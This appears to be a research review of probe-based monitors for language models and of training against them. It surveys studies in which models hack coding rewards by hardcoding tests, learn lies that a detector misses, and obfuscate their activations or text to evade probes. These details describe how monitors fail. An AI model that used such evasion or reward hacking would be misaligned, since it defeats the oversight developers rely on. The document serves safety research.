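*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes LAT as needing more than 150,000 examples and sometimes making models much less useful, which is a more pessimistic view than the small MMLU loss suggests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient version that avoids updating all the model's parameters.

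### Whether LAT also helps a monitor

Both LAT papers measured the model's behavior, so they don't show whether a monitor works better on a model trained this way. Bailey and colleagues fitted new monitors to a LAT-trained Llama-3 8B and found that they could still fail. More surprisingly, many of the probes missed the model's misbehavior even when the attack was designed only to cause it.

Their explanation is that a model trained to resist harmful requests contains something like its own harmfulness detector. Anything that makes the model misbehave has to get past that detector, and may also get past a similar external probe. If this is right, safety training and a probe can fail together, so a developer should not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. Anomaly detectors did better on the LAT-trained model than on the original, possibly because LAT makes harmful activations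 more unusual.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how LAT changes a model's activations. They took the differences between Llama-2 7B's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along the two main directions. The share was about 54% in the original model and 74% after LAT.

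The effect of LAT on monitoring is unclear because Abbas and colleagues did not train probes. A more concentrated signal might be easier for a linear probe to detect, but harmful and harmless instructions appeared less separate after LAT in plots of the activations' top two principal components.

A disadvantage of concentration is that the model may depend more heavily on one direction. When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original and 38% for a model trained on disturbed token vectors. With 520 requests, the difference between 17% and 20% could easily be chance, but the LAT model clearly refused less often than the third model.

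### What two OAT-style models learned

A case study from September 2026 examined how this kind of training changes a model. It used OAT-style versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, each with one LoRA adapter and six frozen linear probes at different layers.

Most of the analysis concerns the parts of the adapter that write to the residual stream, which are in the attention and MLP outputs. One can split each part into separate channels. A channel responds to one input pattern v and writes along one output direction u, so for an input x it changes the probe's score in proportion to

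σ × (v · x) × (w · u)

Here σ is the channel's strength, and w · u is the cosine between its output and the probe's direction. Training fixes σ and w · u, but v · x depends on the input.

The adapters had learned to write along the probe's direction. The cosine between the leading channel and that direction was 0.59 to 0.66 in the 1B model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the 3B model, while two random directions in spaces of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The response was also nearly one-dimensional. When the researcher pressured the model to misbehave while keeping the probes' scores low, the leading channel accounted for 96% to 102% of the adapter's change along the probe's direction. (The share can exceed 100% because other channels partly cancel the leading channel's contribution.) The adapter also wrote in other directions, but these hardly affected the score.

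The researcher tested whether the part of the adapter's output along the probe's direction helps the monitor or helps hide the behaviour. The test removed only that part and compared the effect with removing an equally large part in a random direction. Under the lightest pressure tested, removing the probe-aligned part lowered detection by 10.6 percentage points more than the random removal in the 1B model, and by 7.8 points more in the 3B model. The average score also fell in both models at all four levels of pressure, so this part of the adapter's output helps the monitor.

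However, removing the signal also lowered scores on harmless prompts, so the signal is not specific to harm. In the 1B model, the adapter's response to disturbed harmless prompts was 71% to 84% as large as its response to disturbed harmful ones. The adapter may therefore respond partly to the disturbance itself, which could cause false alarms on unusual but harmless inputs.

The adapter also had indirect effects. Switching off the parts that read from the residual stream changed the output of the parts that write to it, mostly through the model's original weights. A developer who checked the adapter only for a strong probe-aligned channel would miss much of how the defence works.

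### Two ways the signal failed

The probes caught every harmful answer when the pressure was aimed only at making the models misbehave. When it was also aimed at the probes, enough pressure still defeated both monitors. The table shows values along the probe's direction, averaged over the layers with probes. Positive values mean the probe scores an activation as more harmful.

| | 1B model | 3B model |
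|---|---|---|
| **Change in the full output of the writing parts** | | |
| Lightest pressure | −0.100 | −0.062 |
| Heaviest pressure | −0.307 | −0.527 |
| **The adapter's own contribution** | | |
| No pressure | +0.005 | +0.062 |
| Lightest pressure | +0.017 | +0.085 |
| Heaviest pressure | +0.024 | +0.021 |

In the 1B model, the adapter responded correctly but too weakly. Its contribution grew from 0.005 to 0.024 as the pressure increased, but the full output, which also reflects the original weights and all changes in earlier layers, moved 0.307 in the opposite direction. The adapter's increase offset only about 6% of that shift.

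In the 3B model, light pressure increased the corrective signal from its normal value of 0.062 to 0.085, but the heaviest pressure suppressed it to 0.021, about a third of normal. The adapter's weights did not change, so its output directions still matched the probe's. The signal fell because the input to the channel changed, which made v · x smaller. A high cosine between an adapter and a probe is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the cosine measures only w · u.

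These failures suggest different repairs, although nobody has tested them on these models. A developer could train the 1B model more strongly toward high scores, for example by requiring a margin above the threshold. The 3B model would probably also need training that makes the channel respond to a wider range of inputs.

### How much the case study can show

The study had only one training run for each model size, so another run might produce a different mechanism. The 3B model's monitor kept working longer, but two models are too few to show that robustness improves with size.

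It also had no matched control, meaning a model trained with the same adapter and data but without the search for missed cases. Any training that lowers a linear probe's loss pushes activations along w, so the high cosines might have appeared even if the developer had trained only on ordinary harmful and harmless examples. A control would show how much the search added.

The evaluation also used few prompts, the same 20 harmful and 20 harmless ones throughout. The probes raised no false alarms on the 20 harmless prompts, but by the formula for setting thresholds, their true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. A larger set of 500 harmless examples could not serve as an independent check because it was used to set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

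The probes also flagged 95% to 100% of undisturbed harmful requests, most of which the models refused. The probes seem to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model's answer is harmful. A probe like this could raise many alarms in conversations where the model behaved well.

### What a higher cost of evasion is worth

In Bailey and colleagues' test, OAT multiplied the number of steps needed for evasion by 64. Evasion still took only ten hours on one GPU, which a determined attacker with the model's weights could manage. That attacker could also remove the adapter or skip the monitor, so OAT offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

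The extra effort could matter more for a model behind an API, where an attacker may lose the account after repeated alarms. If evasion needed 64 times as many attempts, the developer would have many more chances to notice. But the factor of 64 comes from a test with full access to the model, and it could be larger or smaller when attackers control only text.

OAT also needs labelled examples, because the probe does, so there is no particular reason to expect it to improve detection of an unknown backdoor. LAT may help more with unknown backdoors, since its untargeted version needs no examples of the failure, but its mixed results on text backdoors make it unreliable.

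### What a stronger test would need

A convincing test would train several models with OAT and several matched controls, then measure how the monitor's recall falls as the pressure to evade it increases. It should apply this pressure to each model after training, because resistance to the cases found during training may not extend to new ones. It should also confirm that the harmful behaviour is still present, and include kinds of harm that were not in training.

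Developers have to reset the monitor's threshold after training. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) tested a related defence that trained a 135-million-parameter model to keep a monitor's safety signal active. The threshold calibrated on harmless prompts rose from 1.27 to 4.78. With the old threshold, the monitor might have seemed to catch more harm because it raised more alarms on all prompts, including harmless ones. After this training, the monitor could still fail on new cases.

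Researchers should also fit a new probe to the finished model to see whether it recovers the performance the frozen probe has lost, as Duan's new probes did after routine updates. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training a model through a probe lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, but a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86.

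Finally, the comparison should include a simple check of whether the model refuses, which needs almost no extra compute. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at the same false alarm rate, monitors of internal harm signals did no better than this kind of behavioural check. Part of the difficulty is that safety-trained models refuse nearly all the standard harmful prompts. In 14 of the 15 models tested, refused requests made up at least 95% of the harmful training examples, even after the researchers had tried to add harmful requests that the models answered. A probe trained on such data may learn to detect refusal, and OAT would then train the model to preserve a refusal signal, which is of little use when the model complies.

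## Using a probe as a training signal: changed behaviour or a changed reading

Obfuscated adversarial training teaches a model to set off its probe when it misbehaves. A developer can also penalise the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, hoping to stop the misbehaviour. But the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving honestly or by misbehaving in a way that keeps the probe's score low.

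In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from such a penalty. Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which is unlike normal training, so they built a coding environment in which reward hacking arises by itself. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, in this case by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. They trained models there by reinforcement learning, with a deception probe's score counting against the reward, and sorted the results into three outcomes.

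| Outcome | What the model writes | Why the probe's score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | A real attempt at the problem | There is no deception to detect |
| Obfuscated policy | A hack, usually with a justification for it | The new text produces activations that the probe scores as honest |
| Obfuscated activations | A hack | The model now encodes the deception differently |

The two kinds of obfuscation had different causes. Obfuscated activations came from representation drift, a change during training in how the model encodes a concept, and appeared with or without the detector penalty. Of the two kinds, the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. When the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both high enough, training could produce honest models.

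### Why a reward changes the text

Taufeeque and colleagues show mathematically that policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, should behave this way. The core of the argument is short. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, R(y) the reward for the task, s(y) the probe's score and λ the size of the penalty. Training tries to increase

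J = the average over answers y of R(y) − λ s(y)

Both π and s depend on the model's weights, so the exact gradient has two parts:

∇J = average of [R(y) − λ s(y)] ∇log π(y) − λ × average of ∇s(y)

The first part of the gradient makes high-reward answers more likely. The second part would lower an answer's probe score by changing the activations behind it while leaving the text the same. A policy-gradient method computes only the first part. It treats the reward as a number from outside the model, like the result of a unit test, so no gradient passes through the probe. The penalty therefore changes which texts the model writes, but the update does not favour weights that give the same text a lower score.

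Training still changes the activations, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text. But the penalty does not steer those changes towards a low score.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports supporting evidence from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, where a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when training used its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe.

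### What decides between honesty and an excuse

Many reinforcement-learning methods sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the most common in these studies. In the made-up group of answers below, passing the tests earns 1 point.

| Answer | Test reward | Probe score | Total at λ = 1 | Total minus average | Total at λ = 6 |
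|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest code that works | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.525 | 1.0 |
| Plain hack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.375 | −4.4 |
| Hack with a justification | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.325 | −0.2 |
| Honest code that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.475 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the update makes the plain hack rarer and the justified hack more common. Honest code still earns the most when the model can solve the problem, but the justified hack is its best option when it can't. The justified hack earns less than an honest failure only when λ exceeds 5. If a justification lowered the probe's score to 0, the justified hack would earn more than an honest failure at any λ.

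Honesty therefore depends partly on how often honest work succeeds. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this in models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, using rewards that pay for some claims without checking them. A model might earn *b* for calling a program correct, which no test can prove, and *r* for calling it buggy and giving an input on which it fails. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, their simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

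p × r > b

They tested this in seven conditions, and no run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Their rewards did not include a probe, but a probe penalty on bluffs would act much like a lower *b*. With r = 1, p = 0.6 and b = 0.8, bluffing earns more reward than honesty. A penalty that averages 0.3 per bluff lowers *b* to 0.5, and honesty then earns more.

When p × r was as high as three times *b*, however, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before the training. A large probe penalty might similarly discourage a model from making true statements that the probe tends to flag by mistake.

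The KL penalty helps by making unusual text expensive. If β is its weight and π₀ is the original model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(total reward(y)/β)

Suppose the original model writes one undetectable lie for every 1,000 truthful answers, and a lie earns 2 points while a truthful answer earns 1. At β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odds of a lie by about 22,000, so 96% of the trained model's answers are lies. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by 148, and 13% are lies. A moderate change in β can therefore determine whether the trained model mostly lies, especially when the original model rarely produces the kind of text that gets a low probe score.

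A change in the text can also defeat a probe when the model offers no excuse for its behaviour. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one became unreliable as the model's responses grew longer during training, so the researchers switched to an attention probe designed by Kramár and colleagues. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes a similar result from Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that standard linear probes failed under reinforcement learning while attention-based and max-pooling probes were resistant.

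### When a lie detector produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a less direct use of a probe, in which the detector only helps to label training data. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They trained a linear detector on 5% of the data, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at a middle layer. They then gave the rest of the data simulated preference labels, based on a reward of 1 for the truth, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it flagged. These rewards represent a reviewer who prefers a pleasant lie to the truth unless the detector flags it.

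Lying is still the best strategy if the model knows which lies will pass. If it lied at random and the detector's recall were t, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie earns less than the 1 point for the truth whenever the detector's recall is above a third. Yet models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when recall was below about 75%. They had therefore learned to produce the lies that the detector missed. They were mostly honest when recall was above 90%.

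The training algorithm mattered as much as the detector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, so it gets little feedback about which new lies would get past the detector. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic recall levels. With GRPO, a stronger KL penalty reduced lying towards zero when the detector's recall was about 70%, but made much less difference when recall was about 90%.

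All the evasion in this study came from changed text, not representation drift, because the detector always read the original model's activations, even when Cundy and Gleave scored the trained model's answers. This suggests a partial defence for other training runs, in which the developer passes each new answer through a frozen copy of the original model and probes that copy. Zhang and colleagues similarly replayed agents' transcripts through a second model. This takes more compute, and the copy lacks anything that exists only in the new weights, such as a goal the model acquired during training.

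Evasion was also less complete than it appeared from the number of alarms. One GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold. But many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

These results come from one dataset, in which every lie directly contradicts information in the prompt, and from models that had already been trained to be honest. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers now train reasoning models with smaller and smaller KL penalties, so the protection they found may be hard to keep in practice.

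### Drift that nobody rewards

Representation drift can weaken a probe even when training never uses the probe's score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.376 outside the training domain across four models after such training, which is worse than guessing. The effect varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

An old probe can fail in several ways that need different repairs. The mildest is a shift in the overall level of its scores. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to detect whether the conclusion followed, then froze it. In ten runs, the model learned to claim that nearly everything followed. The frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an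 AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the conclusions that did not follow. The model still represented the right answer, and a new threshold would have restored most of the probe's accuracy.

The direction can change too. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, fitted probes before and after GRPO training and found an average cosine of 0.44 between the old and new directions, an angle of about 64 degrees. The directions differed most around layer 15, near the middle of the model. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary cosine may exaggerate how differently two probes behave. Still, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a frozen probe did lose performance over a GRPO run on a coding reward, falling from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting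 recovered about half of the loss. The rest may have occurred because the information had faded or because a linear probe could no longer read it.

Refitting also worked only partly in the coding environment of *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Bottman and Oblomkov write that new probes trained on that task still separated hacked code from honest code, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. Refitting therefore helps a developer who knows what kind of hack to look for much more than one who wants a general lie detector.

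A probe's AUROC can fall below 0.5 even when the truth can still be read from the model's activations. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either. For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the truth was still available, although this probe had more training data and may have read a retained copy of the prompt.

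Jayabahu's experiments also show that refitting can cause an error. With one version of the instructions, a probe refitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a frozen probe from another version had 0.986. Both were perfect on ally trials, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the refitted probe's failure. Data for refitting a deception probe therefore need to include lies as well as honest answers.

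The KL penalty limits drift only indirectly, because it compares output probabilities. The rotated model from the start of this account has exactly the same outputs as the original, so its KL penalty would be zero even though every old probe would fail. In practice, keeping the outputs close to the original's reduces the pressure on the weights to change, which probably reduces drift without preventing it.

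### Passing the gradient through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the probe more directly, by passing the gradient through it into the model. Training now includes the part of the earlier formula that accounts for changes in the activations behind a given text. By the policy-gradient argument, this should make obfuscated activations much more likely, and it did when the probe was frozen.

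The researchers used probes as the only signal for alignment. For harmfulness, they started with Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed, both of which answer harmful requests. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample eight prompts that invite the unwanted behaviour and eight that do not, and let the current model answer them.
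2. Score every token of the answers with one or more probes.
3. Hold the probes fixed and pass the gradient of the loss back through them to update a LoRA adapter.
4. Run a fixed set of labelled answers through the updated model and refit the probes on the new activations, starting from their current weights.

With frozen probes, the last step is left out. The loss is

loss = (1/|T|) × the sum over tokens t and probes k of max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β × KL

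where T is the set of answer tokens and zₖ(hₜ) is the score of probe k. A token stops contributing to the loss once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. Until then, a linear probe pushes its activation in the direction −w.

The KL term compares the new model with the original on ordinary, harmless instructions. It preserves the model's usefulness but leaves its answers to harmful requests free to change, as they need to here.

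### Why updating the probe changes the result

With frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim. The activations for both harmful and harmless answers had shifted to the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups remained separate, so the model still represented a difference that the probe no longer detected.

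A one-dimensional example shows how refitting counters this. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2, and a harmful token then has a loss of 3. If training moves every activation down by 3.5, harmful answers score −1.5 and the loss falls to zero, although the model writes the same answers as before. A refitted probe would move its boundary down by the same 3.5, so harmful answers would score 2 again and the loss would return to 3.

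Shifting all the activations together therefore stops working. Because the probe is refitted on fixed labelled texts, the lasting way to lower the loss is for the model's own answers to produce activations like those of the harmless texts. The model could also lower the loss by making the harmful and harmless texts impossible to separate, which would destroy the signal. The central safety question about the method is whether training does this.

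The results on 40 held-out harmful prompts favoured updating by a wide margin. The polytopes here combine 16 probes with a non-linear first layer.

| StrongREJECT score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.05 |

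Fitting a new probe from scratch after each step worked about as well as continuing from the old weights. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their first direction during training, so a probe from the start would have been nearly useless by the end. The number of probes mattered less, since polytopes of 1 to 64 probes gave broadly similar results on Mistral.

To measure honesty, the researchers used the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with a non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. In one case, the original model wrote an article claiming that the *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur was real. The true gains are probably smaller than the scores suggest, because each score is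 the best of up to 30 checkpoints, chosen on the same 100 prompts used to calculate it, and has a standard error of about 0.05. All the honesty results also come from updated probes, so they do not show how much the updating contributed.

### Whether fresh probes still work

To check whether training had destroyed the signal, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Wehner and Fritz had found the same for toxicity. On a separate collection of harmful and harmless text, no AUROC fell by more than 0.02.

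New probes also reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 on the models trained with frozen probes. As in the one-dimensional example, the signal was still intact although the frozen probe had failed. Updating the probe improved the model's behaviour but made little difference to how well a new probe could monitor the model afterwards.

The honesty figures are a less secure basis for monitoring than they appear, because the probes were never good at detecting lies told under pressure. They were fitted to lies that a model told on instruction, and their AUROC on MASK, which tests for lies under pressure, was only 0.73 before probe-based training. It was 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so the training did little damage.

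The main test also applied the new probes to answers from existing datasets rather than the trained model's own. The results show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when processing it. They are weaker evidence about whether a probe would catch the harmful answers this model still writes, which got low scores during training. A direct test would collect those answers, label them independently and measure the new probes' recall on them.

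### What the method costs

The probe loss specifies what an answer should not be but gives no example of a good one. After training with updated probes, the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. They often reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe. In other cases they pretended to comply but left out anything usable. A large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, was broken or repetitive text. StrongREJECT counts all of these as harmless, but they would be poor answers to a legitimate question near the boundary of harm. The honesty runs did not have this problem, and their answers remained coherent.

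The selected models mostly remained useful for ordinary tasks, keeping at least 95% of the original average on three benchmarks and refusing no more than 6% of safe requests. Instruction following fell more than the average suggests, from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama with either kind of updated probe. DPO gave similar results on Mistral when trained on 5,000 pairs of answers, so the main advantage of probes was that they needed fewer examples.

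The models also resisted two standard kinds of jailbreak much better than before, but neither attack was adapted to the probes. The researchers cite Bailey and colleagues as a reason to expect that adapted attacks would do better. Removing the models' refusal direction had almost no effect, presumably because they hardly used refusal.

Later training easily undid the improvement, which is more worrying for a developer. After the updated-polytope Llama was fine-tuned further on harmless conversations alone, its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary safety-trained Llama 3 8B only went from 0.11 to 0.12. The probe training may have put a small adapter on top of a model without refusals, which new training then overrode. The researchers did not test this explanation. Until someone does, a developer would have to repeat the safety tests after every update, however harmless the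 new data.

### The dispute over training on internals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025) that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the methods they use to analyse how the model produced it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this rule along with a 2022 warning by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

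The main objection is that the developer loses an independent test. If a developer trains only on outputs, a probe can later provide separate evidence about whether the model is honest or only looks honest. Once the probe has been part of training, a low score could come from any of the three outcomes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The developer would also have less reason to keep looking, since the visible problem would be gone.

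*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but replies that one method might remove a lot of misbehaviour with little damage to interpretability, while another might do the opposite. In *intentional design*, the company Goodfire goes further and presents interpretability as a way to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. One of its principles is to avoid fighting gradient descent by giving the model an easier path to the wanted behaviour, instead of relying on a penalty that it can get around.

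The experiments support the objection in its narrow form. A frozen probe that passes a gradient to the model is clearly unsafe as a training signal, and its low scores after training are worthless as evidence. The broader rule of keeping probes out of training is harder to defend, because representation drift also weakened probes that training had never used. A developer who wants an independent test has to refit or recalibrate the probe whether or not training used it.

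The evidence also suggests that how a probe is used in training matters more than whether it is used. Cundy and Gleave's detector was used only to help with labelling, and it produced honest models when its recall was high. Using a probe as a reward mostly pushes the model to change its text, where people and other monitors can look for excuses. Training on the probe's gradient pushes directly on the activations, which are harder to inspect.

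Updated probes are the hardest case to judge. When a frozen probe fails, the developer can usually train another. Training against a probe that keeps adapting puts pressure on every direction that a probe of its type could use, so a long enough run might leave nothing for any such probe to find. The harmfulness runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lasted only 50 steps, and the honesty runs 30. They showed almost no such loss, except that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after each step. This is encouraging, but weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps.

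Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. To make this check useful, the second monitor should differ from the first in more than its random starting weights. A new linear probe fitted to the same labelled answers has the same blind spots and relies on any spurious cues the first one used. A monitor built from different examples, or one that checks an agent's claims against a record of its actions, would be more likely to detect a model that had learned only to evade the first probe.
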